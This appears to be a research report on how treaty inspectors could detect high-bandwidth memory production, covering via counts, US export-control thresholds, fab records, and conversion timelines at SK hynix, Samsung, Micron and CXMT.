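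Server memory uses stacking only to add capacity, so each die needs few data connections. An HBM maker that left out most of the vias would lose the bandwidth. The 36-fold comparison dates from 2016 and applies only to DDR4. A stacked DDR5 die might have more vias than a DDR4 one, particularly for power, but a count in the thousands would be hard to explain.

Under a microscope, an HBM core die would look different from stacked server memory, an image sensor or a simple interposer. Stacked server memory goes onto an ordinary module, while an HBM stack has fine bumps for connecting to an interposer. An image sensor has an array of light-sensitive pixels where a memory die has storage cells, and a simple interposer has only wiring.

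HBM production is harder to detect from the tools than from the wafers. A via etcher cuts all the holes on a wafer at the same time, so etching 5,000 holes per die should take roughly as long as etching 140. A state that declared 10,000 wafers a month of stacked server memory could therefore justify enough via etchers for a similar number of HBM wafers. Inspectors would have to examine the wafers themselves, because the number of machines would match the declaration.

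### Where US export rules draw the line

A treaty might borrow its definition of HBM from US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines HBM as DRAM whose "memory bandwidth density", the bandwidth of a stack or package divided by its area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The bureau noted that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this threshold. The definition applies whether or not the memory follows the JEDEC standard, so a state couldn't escape it by changing the shape or the connections. It excludes packages that combine HBM with a processor and mainly do processing, because other controls cover those.

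The threshold leaves a wide margin on both sides. An HBM4 stack with the bandwidth that Ma and Patterson give and the dimensions that SK hynix lists would have a bandwidth density of about 11.6. One of the DDR5 chips that Choe examined has a density of about 0.07, even counting only the area of the die. To bring the HBM4 stack under the limit, a maker would have to slow each data wire from 6.4 gigabits a second to about 1.1, losing most of the bandwidth that HBM is designed to provide.

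A second definition, of "advanced-node" DRAM, determines which fabs face restrictions on the equipment and help they can receive. Before December 2024 the bureau set the limit at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. Half-pitch is roughly half the distance between repeating lines in the circuit. Makers could raise density by stacking dies without reducing the half-pitch, so this test missed HBM. The bureau replaced it with limits on cell area and bit density, then broadened both a month later because they still missed some production it wanted to cover.

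Under the revised definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), DRAM is advanced if it has a cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, a density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vias per die. The table compares these criteria and the HBM threshold with measured products. The bandwidth figures and the density of the HBM3 stack are calculated.

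| US criterion | Commodity DDR5 | HBM | Could an inspector measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per mm² | About 0.07 | About 11.6 (HBM4) | Yes, on a finished stack with a suitable tester |
| Cell area below 0.0026 µm² | 0.0020–0.0023 µm² | Probably similar on the same process | Yes, with an electron microscope and a sample to destroy |
| Bit density above 0.20 Gb/mm² | 0.213–0.241 | 0.16 (HBM3 die), about 1.3 (stack of eight) | Yes, from the capacity and the area |
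| More than 3,000 vias per die | None in an unstacked die | More than 5,000 (HBM2) | Yes, once the vias exist |

The criteria for cell area and bit density can't separate HBM from commodity memory. All three of Choe's DDR5 dies meet both, although none would have met the stricter limits of December 2024. An HBM3 die's bit density falls below 0.20, so the density criterion can make a commodity die look more advanced than an HBM die. The bureau avoids this problem for finished HBM by dividing the capacity of the whole stack by its footprint, but an inspector looking at a single wafer has no stack to measure.

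Cell area is also the hardest of these quantities to measure. A square cell at the legal limit would be 51 nanometres on each side, too small for an optical microscope to resolve. Choe's figures show that a commercial laboratory can measure cell area, but the work is slow and the result would not distinguish HBM from DDR5.

The via count is much closer to what inspectors need, because it applies to wafers as well as stacks and the limit of 3,000 falls between stacked DDR4 and HBM2. But the top die in an HBM stack needs no vias, so a wafer of top dies would pass as commodity memory unless someone examined the layout. A maker might also get an HBM die below 3,000 by using fewer spare and power vias. A treaty could set a lower limit, perhaps 1,000, and stacked DDR4 would still be well below it.

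US rules also require some exporters to count stacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets some exporters send HBM to packaging sites in restricted countries without applying for a licence. For certain sites, the exporter must compare the number of stacks it sent with the number in the finished chips that come back. A difference of more than 1% is a warning sign that the exporter must resolve or report. The exception applies only to HBM below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, a limit separate from the threshold of 2 that defines HBM. Inspectors could use the same kind of count where declared stacks are packaged with processors, but it wouldn't detect stacks that a state never declared.

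### Tools, records and shipments

Export rules describe the tools for making vias in enough detail to start an inspector's checklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security controls via etchers that can cut silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute, keep the depth uniform to within 2% across the wafer, and make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. It also controls the etchers that expose vias from the back of a thinned wafer. These etchers have sensors that detect when the etch has reached the vias, and they can correct for uneven grinding.

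A plant needs few via etchers. At 7 micrometres a minute, etching vias as deep as UMC's would take just under eight minutes. One etching chamber running without a break could process about 5,600 wafers a month, or perhaps half as many after allowing for loading, cleaning and repairs, so four chambers might be enough for 10,000 wafers a month. They would stand among hundreds of machines, many of them other types of etcher, so inspectors would need model numbers and specifications as well as a tour of the building.

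The legal definition would also miss some usable machines. A via has to be only slightly deeper than the final thickness of the die. For a die 40 micrometres thick, vias 5 micrometres wide need to be a little more than eight times as deep as they are wide, below the legal ratio of ten. UMC's vias had a ratio of nine. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose ten because it believed this separated advanced packaging from older processes. That is reasonable for export controls, but inspectors looking for diversion should ask about every deep silicon etcher in the plant.

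Thinning and bonding tools are easier to interpret because commodity production has less use for them. A plant that declared only ordinary DDR5 would have to explain temporary bonders and debonders, infrared alignment tools and precise die stackers. It would also have to explain machines that check the shape of bumps, which Patel and colleagues say Camtek and Onto supply. The bureau already tells exporters to be suspicious when a fab orders equipment too advanced for its stated products, and inspectors could apply the same test to a plant's purchase records. Inspectors couldn't rely on export controls to keep the tools out, since AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies kept buying HBM equipment in the year after the December 2024 controls.

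Records of how wafers move through the fab could be even more useful. Fab software tracks which machines each batch has gone through and the recipe it received at each one. An HBM batch would normally have a deep etch and a copper fill before the metal wiring, steps that an ordinary DDR5 batch would skip. The plant controls these records and could falsify them. Inspectors could make this harder by choosing batches on the factory floor and checking under a microscope that the wafers match their recorded history.

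Wafers leaving a commodity fab would normally be full thickness, with finished wiring and no vias. Wafers with buried vias or without any wiring would be unusual, and a thinned wafer still attached to a carrier would suggest HBM packaging on site. A state could give an innocent explanation for each, so inspectors would want to know where the wafers were going and what happened to them there.

### What is visible from outside

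An HBM fab has no obvious external feature that a DDR5 fab lacks, so satellite images can show a new building, an extension or a large delivery of equipment, but not what the wafers inside will become. Outsiders know the purpose of SK hynix's planned packaging plant in Cheongju because the company announced it. Patel and colleagues publish a Google image of XMC's fab in Wuhan with a caption that identifies it as a DRAM and HBM plant. They presumably identified it from what they knew about the company.

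Satellite images might show that two buildings are connected. The bureau warns exporters to watch for a bridge or tunnel between a fab that makes advanced chips and one that supposedly doesn't, and it treats the two as a single facility unless the exporter or the fab can resolve the concern. Images could show a new bridge between a DRAM fab and an unexplained packaging hall. They probably wouldn't show a tunnel once construction was over, and they couldn't show whether a van was carrying HBM wafers or something else.

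Electricity use is unlikely to be a reliable sign of diversion at the fab. HBM adds fewer than ten steps to a process of about 700, so a plant that switched a fifth of its wafers to HBM without changing total wafer starts would carry out less than 0.3% more steps. Power use per step varies, so this is only a rough guide to the change in electricity demand, but ordinary changes in weather, maintenance and product mix could easily hide an increase of that size. A sudden rise in electricity use at a packaging site would be more informative, but inspectors would still have to visit to find out whether the site was stacking memory or packaging something else.

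Building size has a similar weakness. Cleanroom area only loosely limits how many wafers a fab can process, and an HBM wafer takes up about as much space in most of the machines as a DDR5 wafer. Stacking needs extra room, but a state could put the stacking machines in an existing packaging plant or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Remote sensing is therefore better for finding sites to inspect than for determining what a declared fab makes.

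### Wafers that leave before the via step

A state could also avoid making vias at the declared fab by building only the transistors and capacitors there, on wafers with an HBM design, and sending the wafers to an undeclared site for the vias and wiring. Inspectors could then examine every tool and wafer at the declared fab without finding a via etcher or a via. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes a related problem with processors, where a foundry that doesn't control final packaging may not know what its chips will become.

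This arrangement would be expensive to set up. The hidden site would need lithography, deposition, etching and plating equipment for the wiring as well as the vias, so it would itself be a small fab. Moving half-finished wafers between sites would also risk contamination and damage. The declared fab would be shipping wafers without wiring, which a commodity memory maker has little reason to do.

A state could also finish the wiring at the declared fab and make the vias afterwards, using the via-last method. The outgoing wafers would then look much more like ordinary DRAM, and the hidden site would need less equipment. No current HBM supplier works this way, so the state would be relying on an unproven process. It might still accept a lower yield or a slower product if that made the diversion harder to detect.

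Both routes require a die with room for thousands of vias. Inspectors could check for such a die by comparing the layout on outgoing wafers with a reference image of the declared DDR5 die. If the state refused to let them see the layout, finding no vias or via tools would show only that the fab wasn't making vias at the time. The fab's wafers could still be made into HBM elsewhere.

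## How fast established makers have switched between DRAM and HBM

An established maker with spare TSV tools and stacking lines could probably convert a commodity DRAM line to HBM production in six to seven months. If it had to buy the TSV tools first, it would need roughly 13 to 19 months. These estimates combine figures from separate reports, because published accounts of conversions usually leave out the start date, the finish date or the wafer counts. But SK hynix, Samsung and Micron have spent most of the time since 2023 racing to add HBM capacity, so their record is a reasonable guide to cases A and B when a maker has no need to hide the conversion.

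### Conversions at SK hynix, Samsung and Micron

SK hynix's M10F plant in Icheon is the closest precedent for a declared memory plant switching to HBM. The company converted DRAM packaging lines there into HBM packaging lines in 2025, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix HBM expansion*, which relays the South Korean newspaper ETNews. Workers added or replaced some machines and changed the materials. The company then got permits from the local fire department, and production was running within about a month. The conversion raised SK hynix's total HBM capacity from 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month. TweakTown doesn't report when the work began, so the case doesn't show how long such a conversion takes. It does show that a maker can convert packaging lines inside an existing building, presumably using wafers with vias made at another site.

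For a larger expansion, SK hynix built a new fab, M15X, in Cheongju. In April 2024 it told investors that the fab could open by the end of 2025 if construction started at once, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X to Open by End of 2025"*. *SK hynix begins installing equipment at new HBM hub in Korea* (2025) reports that tools began to arrive in October 2025. The first production target was 10,000 wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Launches M15 Pilot Line for 1b DRAM Production* (2025). By April 2026 the fab was increasing early production, according to Hsiao's *SK Hynix M15X reportedly ramps early production*. The whole project took about two years, with only the last six months coming after the first tools went in.

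Samsung's changes at its Pyeongtaek campus are harder to interpret. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Focus Could Limit DRAM Growth Through 2026* (2025) describes plans to bring the P3 fab to 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to start a second phase of P4 at 60,000 a month by the second quarter. It gives no earlier figure for P3. Samsung was also preparing to convert Line 17 at its Hwaseong campus to 1c, the DRAM generation it uses for HBM4. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025) describes a company-wide plan to increase 1c from 60,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 200,000 a month at the end of 2026.

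None of these figures are specific to HBM, because a 1c line can also make commodity memory. SK hynix will likely use its first 1c lines at Yongin, a new site, for commodity DRAM, according to 张 in *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期*. In September 2025, industry sources still couldn't confirm the final use of one part of P4, although TrendForce expected work on its cleanroom to begin within months. An inspector who knew only a fab's DRAM generation and wafer count would also have difficulty telling whether it made HBM or commodity DRAM.

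Samsung is adding HBM packaging capacity in two ways. At Cheonan, it is phasing out the packaging of Exynos phone processors and reusing the equipment for HBM, according to Tsai (2026), in *Samsung's Cheonan plant reallocates packaging capacity from Exynos to HBM*. At Onyang, where it has assembled and tested commodity memory for 35 years, it is building a separate HBM packaging plant. 이 (2026), in *'범용 조립'서 'AI 메모리 심장'으로…온양에 모인 삼성의 카드*, reports that Samsung broke ground in November 2026 and aims to start operations in June 2028. The planned time from groundbreaking to operation is 19 months for a packaging plant alone, even though local authorities cut permit time by a third.

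Micron is turning its A3 fab in Taiwan into an advanced packaging line and plans to add 25,000 wafers a month at Hiroshima in Japan by late 2027. It has also bought a fab with a finished cleanroom in Tongluo, Taiwan, for about $2 billion. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ HBM Cleanroom Race* (2026) reports that this saves Micron more than a year over building from scratch, but mass production there will not start until 2027.

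Company totals give a better idea of the overall pace than any single site. The figures below are HBM wafers a month.

| Maker | End of 2024 (forecast) | 2025 | End of 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 120,000 | 160,000–170,000 | not published |
| Samsung | 130,000 | 170,000 | 250,000 |
| Micron | 20,000 | 40,000–50,000 | 100,000–110,000 |

The 2024 forecasts are TrendForce's, as reported in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%* and by Asia Business Daily. TweakTown gives the 2025 figure for SK hynix as a target, and SamMobile (2025) suggests that the company met it. Samsung's later figures also come from SamMobile. Micron's come from 권 (2026), *美 마이크론, HBM 생산능력 2배 확대…삼성·SK 격차 줄인다*.

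The fastest expansion in the table is Samsung's plan to add 80,000 wafers a month of capacity during 2026. That is an average increase of about 7,000 wafers a month every month, across all its sites and with free access to toolmakers. Inexperience can delay even a good DRAM maker, as Micron's record shows. Securities firms had expected Micron to reach 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Asia Business Daily reports that people in the industry blamed Micron's inexperience with TSVs for a later, much lower forecast. Micron reached 40,000 in 2025, up to a year late.

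### How long each part takes

Changing the masks takes very little time. Xebec asked about switching on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, in *How "fungible" are memory maker fabs for switching between memory types?* A participant who had run fabs replied that there is no downtime beyond changing masks in the lithography machines. An anonymous forum post is weak evidence, but the reply is consistent with the many production steps that ordinary DRAM and HBM share. It applies only if the maker already has HBM masks for the DRAM generation that the fab runs. A fab built for an older generation might also need new process equipment.

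Making the wafers takes much longer. TrendForce estimates, as reported by I-Connect007, that HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, 1.5 to 2 months longer than DDR5. Another SemiWiki participant put the time for ordinary memory at about five months. Adding TrendForce's 1.5 to 2 months gives 6.5 to 7 months for HBM, consistent with its estimate of more than two quarters. The extra time covers the TSV steps, thinning, stacking and testing. If wafer processing took 45 days, the low end of Micron's range, the first stacks could be ready in about three months, but the newest DRAM probably takes much longer to process.

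TSV tools cause the longest delay for a maker that lacks them. TrendForce's *Suppliers Amp Up Production, HBM Bit Supply Projected to Soar by 105%* (2023) estimates that delivery and testing take 9 to 12 months. The estimate dates from the start of the AI boom, and lead times may have changed since. A maker could get the tools sooner by moving them from another of its sites, if they aren't needed there.

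Stacking and test tools may arrive sooner. *“AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* (권, 2026) reports that in November 2026 SK hynix was discussing orders for machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4, and planned to have them in full operation in the first half of 2027. That would be less than eight months from negotiation to full use. Such plans often slip, however. A month earlier, 张 had reported that some of SK hynix's HBM4 packaging tools, due in late 2026, looked likely to arrive in 2027.

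Yield then takes time to improve. Makers needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields on HBM3 and on eight-die HBM3E, according to TrendForce's Avril Wu in I-Connect007's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges*. Samsung's HBM4 yield took about as long to rise from below 60% in February 2026 to nearly 80% in August. TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) still put the yield of Samsung's DRAM dies for HBM4 below 60% in April, so much of the improvement may have come in the last four months. These were all new products. A maker moving a mature HBM product to a second plant would have less to learn but would still have to tune the new tools.

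Customer approval can take longer than any of this. SK hynix could make working twelve-die HBM4 stacks more than a year before it sold them in quantity. Their yield in testing had reached 70% by February 2025, up from 60% at the end of 2024 (TrendForce, *SK hynix Fast-Tracks HBM4 Development*, 2025). The company began mass production and shipments in the second quarter of 2026 and expected full-scale production only in the second half (Asia Business Daily, *SK hynix Rebuts 'AI Investment Slowdown' Concerns*). The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK hynix had to adjust the chip design during approval to meet Nvidia's speed requirements. Some of the delay may also have been a wait for Rubin, the Nvidia processor that uses HBM4.

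### Timelines for cases A and B

Many of these parts can overlap. A maker can install stacking tools while it waits for TSV tools. It can also start HBM wafers before the TSV tools are ready, because the wafers don't need vias until their transistors and capacitors are finished. If making those takes about three months, the maker could start the first wafers about three months before it expects the TSV tools to work. The remaining steps have to follow in order, since a die needs vias before it can be stacked.

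The table shows months from the decision to switch. The totals are inferences because they combine the published ranges with an assumed three months before the via step.

| Stage | Case A: tools and design in place | Case B: design in place, too few tools |
|---|---|---|
| TSV tools ready | Month 0 | Months 9–12 |
| Stacking and test tools ready | Month 0 | During the wait for TSV tools |
| First HBM wafers started | Month 0 | Months 6–12 |
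| First finished stacks | Months 6–7, perhaps 3 at the fastest | Months 13–19 |
| Stable yield | Soon after the first stacks | Up to six months after the first stacks |
| Customer approval | A state could skip it | A state could skip it |

The low end for case B assumes that everything overlaps as planned. The high end assumes that the maker waits for the TSV tools to pass their tests before starting any HBM wafers. Both assume an existing cleanroom with space for the extra machines. Judging by M15X and Onyang, a new building would add a year or more.

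An annual inspection could miss a case A switch. With visits every three months, inspectors would get at least two chances to find HBM wafers on the line before the first stacks were finished, or at least one on the fastest schedule. A state could shorten this period by stockpiling HBM wafers that already had buried vias. It would then only need to thin, stack and test them, which should take less than two months. But it would have to hide the stockpile until then, and an inspector who found it could identify the wafers with an infrared microscope.

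Case A also requires spare capacity on the TSV and stacking lines. If those lines are already full of declared HBM, the plant can't make more just by starting more wafers. The most worrying plant is therefore one that used to make HBM, now makes commodity memory and still has the tools.

### The return to DDR5 in 2026

Such plants may already exist, because rising commodity memory prices gave both South Korean makers a reason to favour DDR5 in 2026. The reports describe several changes, most of which did not involve converting an HBM line.

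SK hynix mainly slowed its upgrade to HBM4. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026), relaying the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz, reported in June that the company was cutting back the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4. An unconverted line can keep making HBM3E, so the change did not by itself produce any DDR5. TrendForce also cut its forecast of SK hynix's HBM4 shipments for the year from 4.5 billion to 4 billion gigabits, a difference of about 1.3 million 48-gigabyte stacks, but it linked the cut to a delay in mass production.

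The second change was new capacity. In *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, Wang (2026) reported that by July both companies were giving "additional or flexible" capacity to DDR5 for servers and other conventional memory, while keeping the HBM volumes they had promised customers. Samsung was also adding commodity DRAM at Hwaseong, where it had emptied an old NAND flash fab. In *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*, Chen (2026) expected this to raise Samsung's commodity DRAM capacity by about 15% by the end of the year. Neither change required the makers to take HBM tools out of use.

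The best evidence for a real switch from HBM to commodity memory is TrendForce's finding that SK hynix moved some HBM capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5. The published accounts don't identify the lines, the number of wafers, or what happened to the TSV tools. The tools probably stayed in place, because DDR5 wafers can skip them, and removing them would cost money and make it harder to return to HBM.

SK hynix also had good reason to keep that option open. In August, TrendForce reported that the company was discussing more HBM4 equipment with suppliers, and despite the delays in October, it was discussing orders again in November. These plans changed faster than a fab could carry them out. If SK hynix had started extra DDR5 wafers in June, it would have shipped the first finished chips in about November, when it was preparing to expand HBM again.

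Samsung had considered a larger move in December 2025. *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, 2025) reports that it might shift 30–40% of its HBM3 and HBM3E capacity, freeing up to 80,000 wafers a month. Those numbers don't fit together well, because Samsung's entire HBM capacity was about 170,000 wafers a month, and 40% of that is only 68,000. TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* gives a more plausible version, in which the 30–40% refers to all of Samsung's capacity on 1a, an older DRAM generation, and the company would convert it to 1b or 1c. That would take much more work than changing masks, because the lines would have to run a new DRAM process. It would also leave the fab less ready to return to its old HBM product.

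### The fab or the packaging line

People in the industry seem to disagree about how hard switching is. The SemiWiki participant who had run fabs described it as doing a new design and running it through the fab, while Patel and colleagues treat TSV tools as the main bottleneck. Another participant in the SemiWiki discussion thought packaging could not be switched between HBM and DDR, and recalled that the fab had not limited HBM output at any of the three makers. One of them was short of materials and tools for thermocompression with non-conductive film.

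These views are compatible because the first is about how long the fab has to stop work, which is hardly at all, and the second is about how many stacks the company can finish, which depends on its TSV and stacking tools. The former fab manager also noted that HBM adds TSVs and that stacking happens separately. Both sides agree that most of the wafer fab can serve either product and that it doesn't limit how fast a maker can switch.

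TrendForce also assumes in its forecasts that makers can start as many HBM wafers as their TSV tools can handle. In I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer*, TrendForce used each company's TSV capacity to estimate that HBM would take 35% of wafers on advanced DRAM processes by the end of 2024, with DDR5 and LPDDR5X taking the rest.

The disagreement is over whether TSV tools or bonders run out first. The answer has probably changed as makers added one and then the other, and it may differ between companies. If a plant makes its own vias, inspectors can count its TSV tools to get an upper limit on its HBM output, but the stacking line may keep actual output well below that limit.

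### What commercial conversions cannot show

A state making HBM in secret would not face the same delays as a company. It could skip customer approval, since it would be its own customer. It could also accept poor yields and run each stack at whatever speed that stack could reach. SK hynix's twelve-die stacks had a 60% yield at the end of 2024, and a state could have attached the working ones to processors more than a year before the company began selling HBM4.

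Companies also slow down for commercial reasons. SK hynix delayed HBM4 upgrades because it could earn more from DDR5. A government could ignore the price of DDR5, pay for night shifts and speed up permits, although Samsung has already done some of this. In response to heavy demand, it added night shifts at Pyeongtaek and moved up completion of the P5 cleanroom by more than six months, but P5 still won't start production until late 2027. Spending more and working urgently seems to cut months from construction, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to process a wafer.

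In other respects, secrecy would make a state slower. SK hynix could negotiate with several suppliers at once, send machines back if they failed and call in the supplier's engineers. A state buying TSV tools for an undeclared purpose might have to use intermediaries or buy second-hand machines, and it might get no help with installation. The published lead time of 9 to 12 months is for an open purchase by a valued customer. A secret purchase could take much longer, but there is no way to estimate how much longer from the commercial record.

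The state could avoid this problem by openly ordering the tools for a product it was willing to declare, such as stacked server memory. It could install and test them in front of inspectors, then make the declared product for a year or two. The plant would then have finished the slow part of case B before any violation began and would be in case A, about half a year from its first HBM stacks. An agreement that measured warning time from the first HBM wafer would miss this preparation. Requiring states to report orders for TSV tools could give up to a year more notice if inspectors treated the tools as potential HBM capacity from the day of the order.

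## CXMT: a commodity DRAM maker learning to make HBM

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) went from its first reported purchases of HBM tools to limited production of HBM3E in a little over two years. It is the closest real example of case C, in which a commodity DRAM maker starts with neither an HBM design nor the tools. Most of what outsiders know about the programme comes from unnamed sources and bank analysts, so its dates are less certain than those for the three leading makers.

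### From DDR4 to HBM3E

CXMT was already mass-producing ordinary DRAM when it started learning to make HBM. The company was founded in 2016, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. By December 2024 it was running two fabs in the Chinese city of Hefei, one making 100,000 wafers a month for DDR4 and the other 50,000 for DDR5. TechPowerUp (2024) cites a Citigroup estimate that about 90% of the DDR4 dies and 80% of the DDR5 dies worked. Only 50% of the DDR5 dies had worked when production began. Financial News' *China’s CXMT Surpasses 10% DRAM Market Share* (2026) reports that the company's share of world DRAM revenue rose from below 1% in 2023 to 10% in the second quarter of 2026.

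CXMT's first HBM product was HBM2, a generation the leading makers had long since moved past. In December 2024 TrendForce relayed a report by the Chinese outlet MyDrivers that CXMT had begun buying HBM2 equipment in the third quarter of that year, including machines for TSVs and stacking. Customers were already receiving samples, and MyDrivers expected low-volume production by mid-2025. Tom's Hardware had earlier reported in *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* that HBM2 was already in mass production, which seems to have been premature.

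CXMT turned next to HBM3, but mass production was delayed. In November 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Mujtaba's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the target then moved from the first half of the year to the second. By May 2026, CXMT was sending HBM3 samples to Huawei and other Chinese chip designers and still aimed to start mass production by the end of the year, but Digital Today noted that DIGITIMES now thought this unlikely.

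HBM3E then overtook it. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, citing The Information, reported on 1 September that CXMT had begun trial production. In "risk production", a maker starts wafers before customers have approved the product and bears the loss if they reject it. In late October, Reuters' sources expected limited production within two months. According to 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, the bank Morgan Stanley wrote on 5 December that its own checks showed production had started in November.

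The table counts months from the third quarter of 2024, when CXMT reportedly began buying HBM tools.

| Milestone | Date | Months after first reported tool purchases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 samples with customers | By December 2024 | 3–5 or less | Reported |
| Low-volume HBM2 production | Mid-2025 | 9–12 | Expected, start not confirmed |
| HBM3 mass production | First half of 2026, later second half | 16–29 | Planned, start not confirmed |
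| HBM3E trial production | August 2026 | 23–25 | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Limited HBM3E production | November 2026 | 26–28 | Reported by a bank |
| HBM3E yield of 50–70% | Second quarter of 2027 | 31–35 | Target |

CXMT probably started work on HBM before the third quarter of 2024. According to the TrendForce estimate in the previous section, HBM takes more than two quarters to go from wafer start to finished stack. At that pace, the wafers for the December 2024 samples would have entered the fab by about June, before the first reported tool purchases. CXMT may already have had a few TSV tools, or another company may have done the TSV work for it. CXMT must also have designed the die before starting those wafers, so the whole process probably took closer to three years than two.

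### Where the dies are lost

Reuters reported in October that CXMT's yield was 20–30%, against about 70% at SK hynix, but those figures do not show which part of the process was failing. CXMT's HBM3E was also slow, performing in tests more like SK hynix's older HBM3. Popa adds that CXMT had sent customers both a standard design and an update meant to improve yields. A maker still revising its design while preparing for production probably has faults to fix in the die itself.

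One published account, *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) on the Hungarian hardware news site HardverFokusz.hu, splits the yield into 30% for the front end and 70% for the back end, and gives 20% overall. Its wording is garbled, but the numbers are consistent if the front end is wafer production and the back end is stacking. If 30 of every 100 core dies work, and 70% of the stacks built from them work, about 21 of the 100 end up in good stacks. The site doesn't explain where it got the split, so this is weak evidence.

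If the split is right, CXMT's main difficulty was making good core dies. A back-end yield of 70% on a stack of eight dies implies about 95.6% of the bonds succeeded, assuming bad bonds caused all the losses. That is a fair start, although the same rate would yield only 59% on a stack of twelve. The front-end yield is much worse than CXMT's yield on commodity memory. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #17 nm* reports that the company's DDR5 yield had passed 90%. HBM dies are larger, so a random defect is more likely to hit one, but that explains only a small part of the drop. If 90% of DDR5 dies work, dies of twice the area should still yield about 81%.

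The remaining losses could come from the vias, from a newer DRAM process or from dies that work but are too slow. A South Korean article reposted in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a defence forum, describes a core die made on a 16-nanometre process, slightly finer than the 17-nanometre process CXMT uses for DDR5. Tom's Hardware judged in its article on HBM2 that assembling a stack was easier than making modern DRAM. This suggests that a newcomer's delay may come mostly from the wafer fab, whereas TSV and stacking tools mainly limit an established maker.

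In December, Nomura estimated CXMT's yield at about 25% after final testing, and two days later Morgan Stanley put it at about 40%. Both could be right if Morgan Stanley was counting good dies before stacking, since a stacking yield of 63% would turn 40% into 25%. But 林 doesn't explain what the 40% measures, and the banks may have had different sources.

### The plan for 60,000 wafers

Early in 2026 CXMT was aiming for much more than "limited production" of HBM. Digital Today cites reports that CXMT planned to make HBM3 on 60,000 wafers a month, about 20% of its expected capacity of 300,000. That would have exceeded Micron's HBM capacity in 2025.

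CXMT doesn't seem to have carried out this plan in 2026. The start of HBM3 production slipped, and the company's first reported production of recent HBM was HBM3E in November. Popa and 林 don't give a wafer count for that production. CXMT could still devote 60,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2027, but that would now be a smaller share of its output. Nomura expected CXMT's total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 280,000 a year earlier.

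CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai was also delayed, from mid-2026 to the end of the year. If HBM3E production did begin in November, CXMT must have stacked the dies somewhere else or in a part of the plant that was already usable. That capacity may be enough for limited production, but probably not for 60,000 wafers a month.

### Export controls and inexperience

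Another newcomer might not face the export controls that CXMT faced. *CXMT targets 2027 HBM3E launch as China races to close HBM gap* (Liang and Li, June 2025) lists lithography, etching and TSV processes among the areas that US controls affected. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also mentions restrictions on imports of critical equipment. A maker that can't buy the best tools has to use domestic ones, and Digital Today notes that this could slow CXMT's progress on yield. The controls may also have affected the core die. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026) reports that CXMT makes its HBM3E with deep-ultraviolet lithography, which is older than the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that SK hynix uses in some of its DRAM.

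The controls probably limited CXMT's expansion more than they delayed its first HBM stacks. CXMT reportedly bought its first HBM tools before the United States tightened the rules in December 2024, and Chinese companies kept buying such tools afterwards. CXMT also planned to stack HBM3 with MR-MUF, which can use relatively cheap, common equipment.

The controls helped CXMT in one respect, because they also restricted imports of finished HBM. This left Chinese chip designers so short of memory that CXMT could prepare to sell them a slow product, which one of Reuters' sources said would likely cost more than foreign equivalents. Few customers would have wanted it if they could buy freely. A state making HBM for its own use would similarly not need its product to compete in an open market.

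Low initial yields appear to be a matter of learning, and any newcomer should expect them. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, relays a claim by MyDrivers that Samsung and SK hynix had yields of 10–20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024. Neither company publishes these figures, but Morgan Stanley also believes both started below 40%. Both companies had years of experience with HBM and much better access to tools than CXMT. Their yields are now around 70%, so much of CXMT's gap in October may have come from having two years less practice.

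CXMT was also copying a type of product that others had already shown to work, an advantage that the leaders lacked in 2024 and that later newcomers would have too.

### How long case C takes

A capable commodity DRAM maker would probably need two to three years after deciding to make HBM to begin limited production of a fairly recent generation. It might then need about six more months to get at least half of its stacks to work. This estimate rests on a single company and an uncertain start date. The comparable figures are 6 to 7 months for case A and 13 to 19 months for case B.

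A state that accepted older memory could need less time. If CXMT met its target for HBM2, it had small quantities about a year after the first reported tool purchases. HBM2 is much slower than HBM3E, but a state with no other source might still use it. Better access to tools could also save time, though Micron had that access and still started slowly.

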